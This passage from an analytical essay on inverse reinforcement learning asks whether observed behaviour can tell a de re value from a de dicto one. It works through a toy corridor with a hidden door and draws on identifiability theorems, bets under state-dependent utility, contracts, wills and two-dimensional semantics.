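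They also show how to find the background reward. The learner picks a reference state and sets its reward to 0. It builds an environment in which the person can either stay in the starting state forever or move permanently to the reference state. Suppose the learner adds a task reward of −0.5 for being in state *s*. If the person stays, *s* must be worth at least 0.5 to them, and if they leave, it is worth at most 0.5. The learner changes the task reward and repeats, halving the range of possible values each time. If the background rewards lie between −1 and 1, the estimate is off by at most 2⁻ⁿ after *n* tasks, so seven tasks bring the error below 0.01. Extra states don't require extra tasks, since each demonstration covers every starting state.

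A learner that can't choose the tasks has no such guarantee. If it sees the same task over and over, it can only imitate the person. Amin and colleagues bound the number of times the learner here proposes a policy that is worse than the person's own by more than some tolerance. The bound doesn't rule out a first mistake, which could come when somebody finds the door.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need only two environments, for an agent whose behavior fits the entropy model. They begin with what one environment leaves open. Let *π(a|s)* be the probability that the agent takes action *a* in state *s*, *T(s′|s, a)* the transition function, and *λ* the weight of the entropy bonus. Choose any function *v* that gives each state a number. Then the reward

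*R(s, a) = λ log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ T(s′|s, a) v(s′)*,

where the sum runs over the next states *s′*, produces exactly the observed policy. The learner is free to choose one number for every state. An action can be attractive because it pays now or because of where it leads, and a single policy doesn't separate these reasons.

A second environment with a different discount factor or transition function can separate them, because it changes the prospects and leaves the immediate rewards alone. Cao and colleagues prove that two environments determine the reward up to a constant if they are *value-distinguishing*. This means that the equation

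*w₁(s) − γ₁ Σ T₁(s′|s, a) w₁(s′) = w₂(s) − γ₂ Σ T₂(s′|s, a) w₂(s′)*

can hold for all states and actions only if at least one of the functions *w₁* and *w₂* is constant.

In the four-cell corridor, changing the discount factor is enough. If *T₁* and *T₂* are the same, the equation requires *γ₁w₁ − γ₂w₂* to be equal at any two cells the agent can reach in one step from the same cell. The agent can reach cells 1 and 2 from cell 1, cells 1 and 3 from cell 2, and cells 2 and 4 from cell 3, so the quantity is equal at all four. Then *w₁ − w₂* is also constant, and since the discount factors differ, *w₁* and *w₂* must each be constant. An observer who saw how the agent walks when patient and when impatient could therefore work out what each cell is worth to it, up to a shared constant.

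If the learner observes the agent in only one environment, its success depends on where it will use the learned reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove that if the agent is Boltzmann-rational, the learner can find a reward that ranks all policies correctly in that environment. If the agent is optimal, the learner can generally recover only which policies are best there. In either case, optimizing the learned reward is not guaranteed to produce the right policy once the transition function changes.

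One reason is that the learner can shift reward between the possible results of an action without changing its average reward. Suppose an action leads to A or B with equal probability. Rewards of 2 and 2 have the same average as rewards of 1,000 and −996, so they explain the same behavior. If the odds change to 51:49 in favor of A, the averages become 2 and about 22. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions that fit the behavior equally well in one environment can differ by the maximum on their 0-to-1 scale in another, however small the change in environment. This is a worst case, and a learner that avoids extreme rewards would do better. But even that learner can't infer anything about the reward of an outcome that has probability 0 for the agent, because that reward doesn't affect the average.

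### The hidden door as part of the state

The corridor has two versions, one with a hidden door and one without. To include both in a single decision process, let each state consist of a cell and a fact about the door. There are four states without a door and five with one, and no action moves the agent from one version to the other. The agent can step left, step right or shove. If there is a door, a shove from cell 4 takes the agent through to cell 5. Otherwise a shove leaves it where it is, and it always costs 0.1. Stepping right in cell 4 leaves the agent in cell 4 in either version, because the door is shut. At each step the agent receives the reward of the state it ends up in:

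| State | De re reward | De dicto reward |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 4, no door | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 4, door | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 5, door | 0 | 1 |
| Any other state | 0 | 0 |

The two rewards are equal in every state without a door. In states with a door, their difference is 1 in cell 4 and −1 in cell 5, so they do not differ by a constant. Some task must therefore distinguish them, by the theorem of Amin and colleagues.

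The two readings predict different behavior when the agent starts in cell 4, has been told about the door, and γ is 0.9. On the de re reading, staying put is worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, while shoving and coming straight back is worth −0.1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8.9, so the agent stays. On the de dicto reading, staying forever is worth 0 and going through the door is worth 10 − 0.1 = 9.9, so the agent goes through the door.

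If the agent is in the same state but hasn't been told, it thinks it is in cell 4 of a corridor with no door. On either reading, it expects 10 from staying and 9.9 from shoving, because it believes a shove will only hurt its shoulder. It stays on both readings, so the task fails to distinguish them.

The theorems don't cover this case, because a policy in a Markov decision process assigns an action to each state, which requires the agent to tell the states apart. A person who has never noticed the door can't tell "cell 4, door" from "cell 4, no door", so they must do the same thing in both. Amin and colleagues assume that the person behaves optimally in whatever environment the learner picks, which this person can't do without knowing about the door. Their procedure also requires the person to start from every state except the reference state, including cell 5, and anyone who starts there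 has already made the discovery.

Changing the discount factor runs into the same problem. With door states included, the corridor is no longer value-distinguishing, because the functions in the test can take one constant value on the no-door states and another on the door states. This alone does no harm, because the reward is still known up to a separate constant for each version of the corridor, and the agent never has to choose between versions. So patient and impatient behavior would show whether the agent prefers cell 4 or cell 5, but only if the learner could watch the agent in the corridor with the door after the agent had learned about the door.

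If the learner sees only no-door states, the behavior doesn't constrain the rewards of the door states at all. Cao and colleagues note that nobody can identify the reward of a state that the agent can't reach, because there are no actions there to observe. Skalse and Abate remove such states before they begin. IRL software may still print a number for cell 5, but it would mostly reflect the programmers' choices. *MA-UITD* (2026), which presents a method for inferring the rewards of several interacting agents from recordings, warns that estimates for states outside the data depend largely on the method's built-in biases.

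Past choices can support predictions about new circumstances when those circumstances change something people already weigh. In the Danish car study, nobody had observed Danes under much lower car taxes, but a lower tax changes the price of a car, and buyers had already been weighing prices. The corridor agent, by contrast, has never had to choose between cell 4 and a cell farther to the right.

### Ignorance that looks like attachment

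Suppose now that the learner knows about the door and the agent doesn't. A standard IRL learner will assume that the agent knows about it too. Economists who estimate preferences usually prepare for the opposite situation. Rawat and Rust explain that these economists treat apparently random choices as responses to things that the agent can see and the observer can't.

Such a learner would take the agent's behavior as strong evidence for the de re reading, because an agent that wanted the rightmost cell and knew about the door would go through it, but this one stays in cell 4. Suppose the learner starts with even odds and expects the agent to choose the better of staying and shoving nine times out of ten. Staying then has probability 0.9 under the de re reading and 0.1 under the de dicto reading, so each time the agent stays, the odds in favor of de re grow ninefold. After three steps they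 are 729 to 1.

The agent may want the rightmost cell and be standing in cell 4 by mistake. If so, watching the agent for longer makes the learner more confident in the wrong goal, because it treats each step as independent evidence when a single gap in the agent's knowledge explains them all. A learner that did not know about the door would not make this error. A helper that relied on the mistaken inference would leave the agent in cell 4 and have no reason to mention the door.

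This error makes the behavioral model *misspecified*, meaning that it gets the relation between reward and behavior wrong. Skalse and Abate work out which misspecifications a learner can tolerate. A learner that is wrong about *β*, the agent's tendency to make mistakes, can still infer a reward that ranks policies correctly. But even a slight error about the transition function that the agent plans with can leave the inferred reward about half the maximum distance from the true one.

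That result also describes the worst case, and the average case may be milder. In experiments that Skalse and Abate cite, Chan, Critch and Dragan found that wrong models of human behavior can lead to large errors about reward, and that the errors shrink as the models improve. In the corridor, though, the learner's transition function is wrong about only one action in one cell, and that is enough to move the learner from even odds to near certainty in the wrong answer.

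An agent that does know about the door may also stay in cell 4 without being attached to it. People seem to discount the future hyperbolically, for example by giving a reward *t* steps away a weight of 1/(1 + *t*), so their preferences shift as time passes. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Agents with Non-Exponential Discounting* (Skalse and Abate, 2025) gives the example of buying a gym membership, exercising, and then getting the benefits, with rewards of −1, −16 and 30. Beforehand, the plan is worth −1 − 16/2 + 30/3 = 1. At the gym, exercising is worth −16 + 30/2 = −1. A "naive" person, who doesn't foresee this change, buys the membership and then goes home without exercising.

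With the same figures, a naive agent could stay in cell 4 forever while wanting to be in cell 5. Suppose a shove gives a reward of −16 immediately and 30 one step later. Shoving now is worth −1, but shoving two steps from now is worth −16/3 + 30/4, or about 2.2, more than at any other time. The agent plans to shove then, but at every step the best time is still two steps away. Skalse and Abate prove that even unlimited data about people who discount in this way is generally not enough to work out the best policy for someone with the same reward and a constant discount factor.

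### Inferring what the agent knows as well as what it wants

The natural remedy is to infer the agent's model of the world together with its reward. Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, do this for what they call a *construal*, the simplified version of a problem that a person plans with. In their example, Alice wants coffee and strongly prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a courtyard that she can reach only through a building. She doesn't know that the building is unlocked, so she goes to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows this will conclude that she prefers the restaurant.

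Standard IRL calculates the probability of each reward *R* given the behavior and the true transition function *T*. Rane and colleagues replace *T* with the person's unknown construal of it, *T̃*, and calculate the probability of each pair (*R*, *T̃*). They tested both methods on simulated people in grid mazes, where light blue squares marked gaps in obstacles that only some of the people had noticed. In the hardest case, a person preferred a pink goal but, having missed the gaps, could find a route to it in only one of three mazes and went to a yellow goal in the other two. Standard IRL confidently inferred that the person preferred yellow, while inferring *R* and *T̃* jointly gave the correct answer, pink.

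Rane and colleagues also showed the same paths to 100 human participants. In the hardest case, 70% of them identified the right preference, compared with 98% or 99% in the other three. People evidently allow for what others may not have noticed, although the instructions told these participants that walkers might overlook the gaps.

Joint inference would prevent the corridor learner's mistake, but it wouldn't reveal which reading is right. Let *u* be the learner's initial credence that the agent is unaware of the door, whichever value it has. An unaware agent stays in cell 4 with probability 0.9 on both readings. After *n* steps in cell 4, the odds in favor of de re are therefore

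*1 / [u + (1 − u)/9ⁿ]* to 1.

However long the agent stays, these odds never exceed 1/*u* to 1, so the conclusion depends almost entirely on what the learner already thought about the agent's knowledge. The same behavior can raise the probability of the de re reading from 50% to only about 53% if the learner is 90% sure that the agent hasn't noticed the door, but to about 91% if the learner is 90% sure that it has.

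Alice's case is easier because, in the maze where the pink goal was within reach, the simulated person could act on the preference without knowing about the gaps, and chose pink. In the corridor without a door, the de re and de dicto readings never favor different cells, so no similar observation is available. Evidence about *u* would help. If the learner had once seen the agent go through the door to fetch a broom and then return to cell 4, it could rule out ignorance, and the return would be good evidence of a de re value, but the agent would already have made the discovery.

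A learner can also draw the agent's attention to something it may have overlooked. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) describes a robot that asks for more demonstrations, with attention to specific features of a task, when a person's earlier demonstrations leave those features unclear. The robot assumes the same underlying reward throughout, but it treats the new demonstrations as much more reliable about the features it has mentioned. In the corridor example, this approach would stop the learner from reading too much into the agent's early behavior, but the learner would have to point at the wall and mention the door.

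Once a learner infers beliefs as well as rewards, it has to deal with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem that behavior doesn't determine how to divide a policy between a planner and a reward. An agent's beliefs about what its actions will do are part of its planner. Write *p(R)* for the policy that planner *p* produces from reward *R*. The learner that mistakes ignorance for attachment has confused two such pairs:

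*p_informed(R_de re) = p_unaware(R_de dicto)*

Both pairs make the agent stay in cell 4, because the difference in planner offsets the difference in reward. Establishing that the agent was informed would let the learner rule out the second pair.

The original problem has a different form:

*p_unaware(R_de re) = p_unaware(R_de dicto)*

Here the planner is the same in both explanations, so they fit the behavior equally well even if we know that the agent is unaware of the door.

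Rane and colleagues can infer construals and rewards together because they allow very few kinds of planner. Their simulated people notice either all the gaps or none, and plan sensibly given what they notice. Without these restrictions, a learner could also explain Alice's trip to the restaurant by supposing that she hates coffee and plans to get what she hates. Rane and colleagues acknowledge that real situations have countless features a person might overlook, and that a simple list of construals written in advance would not be enough.

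### Wants within a given model of the world

The forum discussion about the robot and the cookie became a disagreement about what IRL assumes. The original poster argued that a machine must determine whether a value is de re, de dicto or de se before it can understand what a person wants. A machine watching people will notice that they care about human suffering. They might care about humans in particular (de re), about whatever has certain traits that humans happen to have (de dicto), or about their own kind (de se). The poster found the de re reading implausible because it would be a remarkable coincidence if, of all the species on Earth, people happened to value their own. The poster thought the de se reading was the most likely because evolution would favor it. A machine that copied a de se value would care about machines.

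The commenter objected that IRL takes a model of the world and of the person's possible actions as given, assumes the person is more or less rational, and expresses the person's wants in terms of that model. So a machine that watched a person go after a cookie would not start wanting one for itself.

The commenter is right about de se values in standard IRL. A reward function assigns numbers to states of the world, and the person is one part of those states, so the function contains no "I" for the machine to apply to itself. The machine would want its own cookie only if its designers rewrote the reward with the machine in the person's place. They might do that if they wanted it to imitate people instead of helping them, and then the writer's worry would be justified.

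For de re and de dicto values, though, the difficulty arises because IRL takes the model of the world as given. In a model without the door, "cell 4" and "the rightmost cell" have the same reward function, so IRL can't express or detect the difference. In a model with the door, there are two reward functions, but the learner can use the agent's behavior to tell them apart only if the agent also knows about the door. The commenter's account of IRL is accurate, and it supports the writer's view that IRL leaves a question open.

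The writer overstates how often a machine needs to determine which reading is right. As long as the cookie fits both readings, the machine can fetch it either way, and the difference matters only if the world or the person's beliefs change. The writer also bases the case for the de se reading on evolution and the improbability of a coincidence, rather than on behavior the machine would observe. Background knowledge of this kind can favor one reading, as it did with Jamal's bedside visits, but the machine has to get it from something other than the choices it observes.

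## Choices that depend on the discovery: tests, bets and advance instructions

An observer who knows that the wall may be a door can offer the agent choices whose results depend on whether it is one. Some of these choices distinguish the de re and de dicto readings before the door is opened, but only if the agent gives some credence to there being a door.

### Paying to find out

Suppose shoving the wall does nothing, because the door has a latch that the agent can find only by examining the wall closely. Being in the right cell is worth 10 to the agent, and its credence that there is a door is 0.02. The agent can give up some value to examine the wall before it settles down.

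A de dicto agent that doesn't check stays in cell 4 and expects 0.98 × 10 = 9.8. If it checks, it ends up in the rightmost cell whether or not there is a door, and gets 10 minus the penalty for checking. Checking is therefore worth 0.2 to it before the penalty. A de re agent gets 10 by staying in cell 4, and nothing it could learn about the wall would make it move, so checking is worth nothing to it. If the penalty is 0.1, only the de dicto agent checks.

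Information is useful to a decision-maker only if it could change the decision. Jamal has no use for a directory of the county's unmarried women if he loves Leila, but he might pay for one if he wants whichever woman is prettiest. The mother gives credence 0.02 to a mix-up in the maternity ward, with 1,000 at stake. If she values whichever child she gave birth to, and a DNA test would let her find that child, she would pay up to 20 for the test.

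Neither answer is conclusive, though. Checking is worth 10*p* to a de dicto agent with credence *p* in a door, so an agent that refuses to pay 0.1 may have a de dicto value and a credence below 0.01. An agent that pays may have a de re value and be curious. For example, a mother who loves the child she is raising might buy the test to learn about inherited diseases.

How much the observer learns depends on how common these exceptions are. If 60% of de dicto agents have enough credence to check at this price, and 20% of de re agents are curious enough to check, then an observer who starts with even odds should think de dicto three times as likely as de re after seeing a check. After seeing a refusal, the observer should think de re twice as likely as de dicto.

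The observer can control for curiosity by also selling a useless check, which tells the agent about the door only after it has committed to staying in cell 4. A curious de re agent should pay the same for both checks. A de dicto agent should pay up to 0.2 more for the useful check, or more than that if it would hate to learn about a door it can't use. But if the agent won't pay extra for the useful check, the observer still can't tell whether it has a de re value or hardly believes in the door.

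### Contracts that differ only if there is a door

The agent's credence stops mattering if the options differ only when there is a door. The observer offers two contracts. Under both, the agent stays in cell 4 if there is no door. If there is one, the observer must place the agent in cell 4 under the first contract and in cell 5 under the second. The no-door terms cancel, which leaves

*EU(first) − EU(second) = p [U(cell 4, door) − U(cell 5, door)]*

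The difference in expected value between the contracts is 10*p* on the de re reading and −10*p* on the de dicto reading. With a credence of 0.02, the preferred contract leads by 0.2, and with a credence of one in a million it leads by 0.00001. The lead shrinks but never changes sign, so any credence above zero gives the agent a strict preference that reveals its value. A painful shove is different because the pain counts even if there is no door, and a 2% suspicion has to outweigh it.

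A real person might ignore a lead of 0.00001 and sign whichever contract lies on top. The observer can test for this by adding to the second contract a bonus that the agent receives only if there is a door. With a bonus worth *x*, the de re agent's preference for the second contract is *p*(*x* − 10), so it switches when *x* passes 10, whatever its credence. An agent that repeatedly switches at the same bonus probably isn't signing at random.

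The bonus at which an agent switches also measures how its motives are mixed. If there is a door, an agent with three parts attachment to cell 4 and one part desire for the rightmost cell values cell 4 at 7.5 and cell 5 at 2.5, so it switches to cell 5 when the bonus exceeds 5.

The agent might ask for a third contract that lets it decide once the door is open. If waiting has no downside, this contract is at least as good for the agent as the other two on either reading, and the observer learns nothing when the agent signs it. The observer could refuse to offer it, but then an undecided agent has to choose anyway.

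### Wills and insurance policies

People sign instructions like these in ordinary life, for example in wills. Jamal, who is married to Leila, could leave his house "to Leila" or "to my widow". The two clauses have the same effect if Leila outlives him as his wife, but different effects if they divorce and he marries someone else.

Courts have had to decide what such words cover when the writer didn't make it clear. English and American courts have usually taken a gift to a man's "wife" to mean his wife when he made the will, and a gift to his "widow" to mean whichever wife survives him. But under the *Wills Act 1837*, English courts read what a will says about property as if the person had signed it just before death, unless the will shows a different intention.

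A gift of a specific item fails if the item has left the estate. HMRC's *Inheritance Tax Manual*, the British tax authority's guide for its staff, contrasts this with a gift of "all the cars which I shall own at my death", which covers whatever cars there are by then. But a specific gift survives a mere change in the item's name or form. Someone with a de re value for heat would treat the discovery that heat is kinetic energy much like such a change.

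The purpose of a document can override the usual reading. In a life insurance case before the High Court of Australia, a barrister argued that the rule about "wife" does not apply to a policy for the benefit of a man's wife and children. The barrister reasoned that such a man probably means to provide for his family, whoever belongs to it, including any children he may have with a second wife.

People often sign without thinking about the case that later arises, so courts need defaults, and the word "wife" alone is poor evidence of what a man wanted. The evidence is much better if he compared both clauses and understood when their effects would differ. Even then, it is evidence only of the value behind that gift. Jamal might leave the house to "my widow" because any widow of his will need somewhere to live, even though he loves Leila herself.

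### Why strength and credence are hard to separate

Bets are an unreliable guide to what people believe, because the same prize can matter more in one state than in another. Decision theorists call this the problem of *state-dependent utility*. Baccelli (2015), in *Do bets reveal beliefs?*, explains it with Mr. Smith, whose wife needs an operation that will either cure her or kill her. Suppose he thinks the chances are even, but would enjoy money half as much if she died. A dollar then counts for twice as much if she lives, so he bets as if her chance of survival were two-thirds. An observer who sees only his bets can't tell him from a man who believes her chance of survival is two-thirds and would enjoy money equally either way.

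The general rule is simple. Multiply the agent's credence in each state by any positive number, divide all its utilities in that state by the same number, and rescale the credences so that they add up to 1. The agent will still rank all its options in the same way. Two quite different de dicto agents could therefore behave alike in the corridor:

| | Credence in a door | Advantage of cell 5 over cell 4 if there is a door | Value of checking |
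|---|---|---|---|
| Keen but doubtful | 0.02 | 10 | 0.2 |
| Lukewarm but suspicious | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 |

The match is perfect only if every other outcome with a door also matters a tenth as much to the second agent as to the first, and every outcome without one matters 1.225 times as much (0.98 ÷ 0.8). The amount the agent will pay for a check reveals only the product of its credence and the strength of its desire.

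The contracts do not have this weakness. If an agent prefers cell 5 when there is a door, rescaling can shrink the advantage of cell 5 from 10 to 1, but multiplying by a positive number can't reverse the preference. The bonus at which the agent switches contracts doesn't change either, because the bonus and the cells belong to the same state, so rescaling multiplies their utilities by the same number.

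The bonus works only if the agent still wants it after the discovery. In another version of Baccelli's story, Mr. Smith would renounce the world if his wife died and would then prefer less money to more. The observer would misread his choices by assuming that a payment would benefit him.

In a third version, nothing would matter to Mr. Smith if his wife died. He is then indifferent among all bets that pay only if she dies, as a man certain that she will live would be. Similarly, an agent that is indifferent between the two contracts may have ruled out the door or never thought of it, but it may also like the two cells equally or be unable to care about anything in a world with a door. The observer can tell which reading is right only if the agent strictly prefers one contract.

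### "This cell" and "the end cell" as rival constants

Researchers who infer credences from bets usually assume that some prize is worth the same in every state. Schervish, Seidenfeld and Kadane showed that the credences they obtain depend on which prizes they treat as constant. Baccelli (2019) illustrates this in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* with two currencies, here called crowns and dollars. A crown is worth a dollar in the first state and half a dollar in the second. A woman doesn't mind whether she gets 100 crowns in the first state or 100 crowns in the second. Her choices are consistent with two different sets of credences. If crowns have constant value, she thinks the two states equally likely. If dollars do, her prize is worth half as much in the second state, so she must think that state twice as likely.

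In the corridor, an observer could treat either "an hour in this cell" or "an hour in the end cell" as the prize whose value to the agent stays constant. The observer might try to measure the agent's credence that there is a door by letting it choose between a bet that pays an hour in cell 4 if there is a door and one that pays the same hour if there isn't. An agent that wants the rightmost cell will bet on no door even if it is 90% sure there is one, because an hour in cell 4 is worthless to it if there is a door. If the observer assumes that the hour is worth the same to the agent either way, the agent will seem to think a door is unlikely.

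An agent with a de re value gives a particular thing the same worth in every state, while an agent with a de dicto value gives the same worth to whatever fits the description in each state. An observer who decides which prizes have constant worth has therefore already assumed which kind of value the agent has. The observer needs to know the agent's credence to interpret a check, but can't measure that credence with these prizes without knowing whether the agent's value is de re or de dicto.

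L. J. Savage, who developed the standard theory of expected utility, proposed including the state in the description of the outcome. The observer would then describe the outcome as "cell 4, with a door beside it", which favors neither reading. But Baccelli objects that Savage's theory would also require the agent to rank impossible options, such as one that delivers "$50 and the operation has succeeded" even if the operation fails. In the corridor, the agent would have to rank being in cell 5 when there is no cell 5. The two contracts avoid this problem because they compare cells 4 and 5 only in the state where both exist.

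### Measuring the credence separately

To interpret a refusal to check, the observer still needs the agent's credence. Baccelli argues in the 2015 paper that choices alone can't fully reveal the credences of someone who has no influence over the event. The solution he examines most closely, by Edi Karni and David Schmeidler, supplements choices with another kind of preference. They would ask Mr. Smith to compare lotteries with stated probabilities over complete outcomes, such as "$50 and the operation has succeeded". Because the probabilities are stated, his answers don't depend on his own beliefs about the operation, and they show how much he values money in each state. The observer can then use these values to infer his beliefs from his ordinary bets.

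But nobody can offer Mr. Smith a choice between $100 with his wife alive and nothing with his wife dead. He can say which he prefers, but he can't act on it. The equivalent in the corridor would be a choice between "cell 4, and there is no door" and "cell 5, and there is a door". The observer would need such comparisons to find out whether a door would be good or bad news for the agent, but the contracts are enough to show which cell the agent wants if there is a door.

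In the 2019 paper, Baccelli finds that choices can sometimes reveal the beliefs of people who don't maximize expected utility, such as those who judge each option by the least favorable of several probability estimates. This result also needs an assumption that choices can't test, and it doesn't help with agents that do maximize expected utility, like the one in the corridor.

The economist Drèze describes two ways to learn more from people's choices. One is to watch them act to change the odds, and the other is to watch them respond to new information. In his example, a sailor planning to cross from Bermuda to the Azores can take on extra crew to make it less likely that a storm would bring down the mast, or wait for tomorrow's forecast. Each option changes the probabilities, and the sailor's preferences among them help to separate his beliefs from his fears. Jamal makes the first kind of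 choice when he objects to a modeling agency that might bring prettier women to the county. The agent in the corridor can't make that kind of choice, because nothing it does affects whether the wall is already a door.

Tsakas (2025), in *Belief identification by proxy*, offers a method that does not require the agent to influence the event. Suppose a woman's husband is paralyzed, and an observer wants to know how likely she thinks he is to recover. Her bets on his recovery are misleading because she values money much more if he recovers. He is in a trial that gives each patient a new drug or a placebo with equal probability, and once his health is settled, she no longer cares which he received. The observer can ask her how likely it is that he got the drug if he recovers, and how likely if he doesn't, then pay her for accuracy on whichever question turns out to apply.

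Suppose she answers 80% and 40%. Half of the patients receive the placebo, so her overall probability that he got the drug must be 50%. If *r* is her probability that he recovers, then 0.8*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) = 0.5, and *r* = 0.25. Her probability that he got the placebo and recovers is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05, so her probability of recovery without the drug is 0.05 ÷ 0.5 = 10%.

The usual method can give a very different answer. If she were indifferent about buying insurance that costs $10,000 and pays $100,000 if he stays paralyzed, an observer who assumed that money mattered equally to her in both states would infer a 90% chance of recovery. The correct figure is 10%, so her indifference means that a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her if he recovers as if he stays paralyzed.

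In the corridor, the observer could tell the agent that someone has reported a door, and that this person is equally likely to be a surveyor or a charlatan who knows nothing about walls. Whichever cell the agent wants, it has no reason to care who made the report once the facts are settled. The observer could pay it to estimate the probability that the surveyor made the report, first supposing there is a door and then supposing there isn't, and use the two answers to calculate its original credence that there is a door. If that credence was 0.02, a refusal to pay 0.1 for a check would count against the de dicto reading.

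Tsakas acknowledges that choices can't confirm the method's main assumptions. The observer must assume that the woman doesn't care about the drug for its own sake, that she accepts the 50% figure, and that the placebo doesn't change her opinion. These assumptions are much safer than assuming she doesn't care whether her husband recovers. But they don't come from her choices, so the method does not refute Baccelli's argument that choices alone are not enough.

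### What the offer does to the agent

All these tests require somebody to describe the discovery beforehand. Karni and Vierø argue in *Awareness of Unawareness* (2014) that a bet makes sense only if people can settle it once the facts are known. A promise to deliver "something neither of us has ever imagined" meets this condition if it applies only when something new turns up, because nobody could keep it if nothing new did.

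However, the observer doesn't have to mention a door. The agent could choose between two instructions for the case where its usual cell turns out not to be the rightmost: "leave me there" and "move me to the rightmost". These instructions use only ideas the agent already has, and they cover hidden doors, sliding panels and any other way the corridor might be longer than it looks. The observer and the agent must be able to describe the mismatch, but they don't have to specify its cause.

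Advance instructions work well for mistaken identity, but they are harder to write for a discovery that changes the categories. People who had never distinguished the heat of chili peppers from the heat of a fire could have agreed on what to do "if heat turns out to be two things", but they would have had little idea what they were choosing between.

Any such offer also draws the agent's attention to the possibility, which is a bigger problem for checks than for contracts. An observer who offers to sell an inspection of the wall hints that there is something to find, and this may raise the agent's credence and therefore the price it will pay. A higher credence does not change which contract the agent prefers.

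More seriously, an agent that had never thought of the door has to extend its utilities to cell 5 when it reads the contracts, so its choice may reflect a value it formed on the spot. A strict preference is good evidence of what the agent wants after considering the door, but weaker evidence of what it wanted before.

The wording can influence the new preference, as with the woman who hears that a door leads to "the rest of the corridor" or to "the room next door". The observer can reduce this influence by describing each option both as a particular cell and by its position: "the cell where you have always stood, which would be second from the right" and "a cell you have never entered, which would be the rightmost". The observer can also offer differently worded contracts to several similar agents. If their choices follow the wording, the observer has learned little about the values they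 held beforehand.

### Caution about the unknown

Karni and Vierø also model a person who expects surprises she can't name. They add one outcome, "none of the above", to the list of outcomes she can describe. Its utility is high if the unknown excites her and low if it frightens her.

Their example is a choice between two medicines. The old one has a long record and no known side effects. The new one did better in trials but might have effects nobody has thought of. Suppose success is worth 10 to a patient and failure is worth 0. The old medicine succeeds 60% of the time, for an expected utility of 6. The new one succeeds 70% of the time, fails 25% of the time, and does something unforeseen 5% of the time. If she assigns the unforeseen outcome a utility of −40, the new medicine has an expected utility of 7 − 2 = 5, so she takes the old one.

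She would still bet that the new medicine is more likely to succeed. Karni and Vierø point out that this combination shows she is aware of her own ignorance. If she thought success and failure were the only possibilities, she would take the medicine she bets on.

The same method could show an observer that the corridor agent suspects it has missed something, but not which cell it wants. Suppose a shove has a 1% chance of leading to something the agent can't imagine, and otherwise leaves it in cell 4. If the agent values the unimagined outcome at 0, shoving is worth 9.9 and it stays put. If it values that outcome at 50, shoving is worth 10.4 and it shoves. Both calculations are the same on the de re and de dicto readings. The agent may worry about losing access to cell 4 or to the right end, but these are the same place until the surprise happens.

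Fear of the unknown can also distort the choice between the two contracts, because the agent has never been to cell 5. Even if it has always wanted the rightmost cell, it may choose cell 4 because it doesn't trust what lies behind the door. The observer can get a clearer answer when both candidates are familiar. Suppose Jamal has known Leila and her cousin for years and is unsure only which of them is prettier. He can say in advance whom he would marry if the cousin turned out to be prettier, and fear of a stranger wouldn't affect his answer.

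## Asking what someone would want if the discovery were true

The observer doesn't need a contract to learn whom Jamal would marry if the cousin turned out to be prettier. It is enough to ask him, but there are two questions to choose from, and they sound much alike:

- Indicative: "If the cousin is prettier, whom do you want to marry?"
- Subjunctive: "If the cousin had been prettier, whom would you have wanted to marry?"

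Jamal answers the indicative question by supposing that he has been wrong about two women he knows. When he answers the subjunctive question, he still believes that Leila is prettier and imagines a county that differs from the real one.

Philosophers often explain the difference with sentences about the Kennedy assassination. Anyone who knows that somebody shot Kennedy should accept that if Oswald didn't shoot him, someone else did. But only someone who believes in a conspiracy would say that if Oswald hadn't shot him, someone else would have. In *On indicative and subjunctive conditionals*, Khoo calls the indicative sentence epistemic, because it depends on what we know, and the subjunctive one metaphysical, because it depends on how things would have gone.

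In the corridor, the indicative question is "If that wall is really a door, which cell do you want?" The subjunctive question is "If the corridor had been built one cell longer, where would you have wanted to stand?"

### Two ways to consider a possibility

The distinction is central to two-dimensional semantics, a theory of how words pick things out. The theory builds on Saul Kripke's work showing that names behave differently from descriptions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Two-Dimensional Semantics* uses the example of Roger Federer. If we imagine that Federer never took up tennis, "the greatest tennis player of all time" picks out somebody else, but "Roger Federer" still picks out Federer. Philosophers call a word *rigid* if it picks out the same thing in every possible situation.

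"Water" is rigid too, but people can be wrong about what it rigidly picks out. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, where the clear, drinkable liquid in the rivers is a different chemical, XYZ. Frank Jackson suggests considering Twin Earth in two ways. If we suppose that it is our actual world, so that the liquid in our own rivers has always been XYZ, then water is XYZ. If we suppose instead that our rivers contain H₂O, as they do, and that Twin Earth is only a possibility, then the liquid in its rivers isn't water.

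On Jackson's account, speakers use a description, roughly "the clear, drinkable liquid in our lakes and streams", to identify what "water" refers to, and they keep using the word for that same substance when they imagine other worlds. David Chalmers holds a similar view. He asks people to consider *scenarios* as actual, where a scenario is a complete hypothesis about their own surroundings.

Adding "actual" to a description can make it refer to the same thing even when we talk about other possible worlds. For example, "the actual inventor of the zip" refers to whoever really invented it, even when we talk about a world where someone else did. Logicians noticed that interpreting such phrases requires two worlds. In "everything that is actually red could have been shiny", "actually red" picks out the red things in this world, and "could have been shiny" describes them in another.

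### A third reading

Values can have the same structure. Someone with a *rigidified* value wants whatever in fact fits a description, and still wants that same thing when imagining possibilities where something else fits it. If Jamal's value is rigidified, he wants whichever woman is in fact the prettiest, and he would want her even in an imagined county where someone else is prettier.

Let *v* be the world the agent takes to be actual and *w* the world it is evaluating. As before, *a* is the particular thing, *D* maps a world to whatever fits the description there, and *g* measures the thing's state in *w*.

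- De re: *U(v, w) = g(a, w)*
- De dicto: *U(v, w) = g(D(w), w)*
- Rigidified: *U(v, w) = g(D(v), w)*

In the indicative question, the agent supposes that it is standing in the corridor with the door, so *v* and *w* are the same. *D(v)* and *D(w)* are then both cell 5, and the rigidified value agrees with the de dicto value. In the subjunctive question, *w* is the longer corridor but *v* is still the four-cell corridor, so *D(v)* is cell 4 and the rigidified value agrees with the de re value.

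| Value | "If that wall is really a door, which cell do you want?" | "Had the corridor been built one cell longer, where would you have wanted to stand?" |
|---|---|---|
| De re | Cell 4 | Cell 4 |
| De dicto | Cell 5 | Cell 5 |
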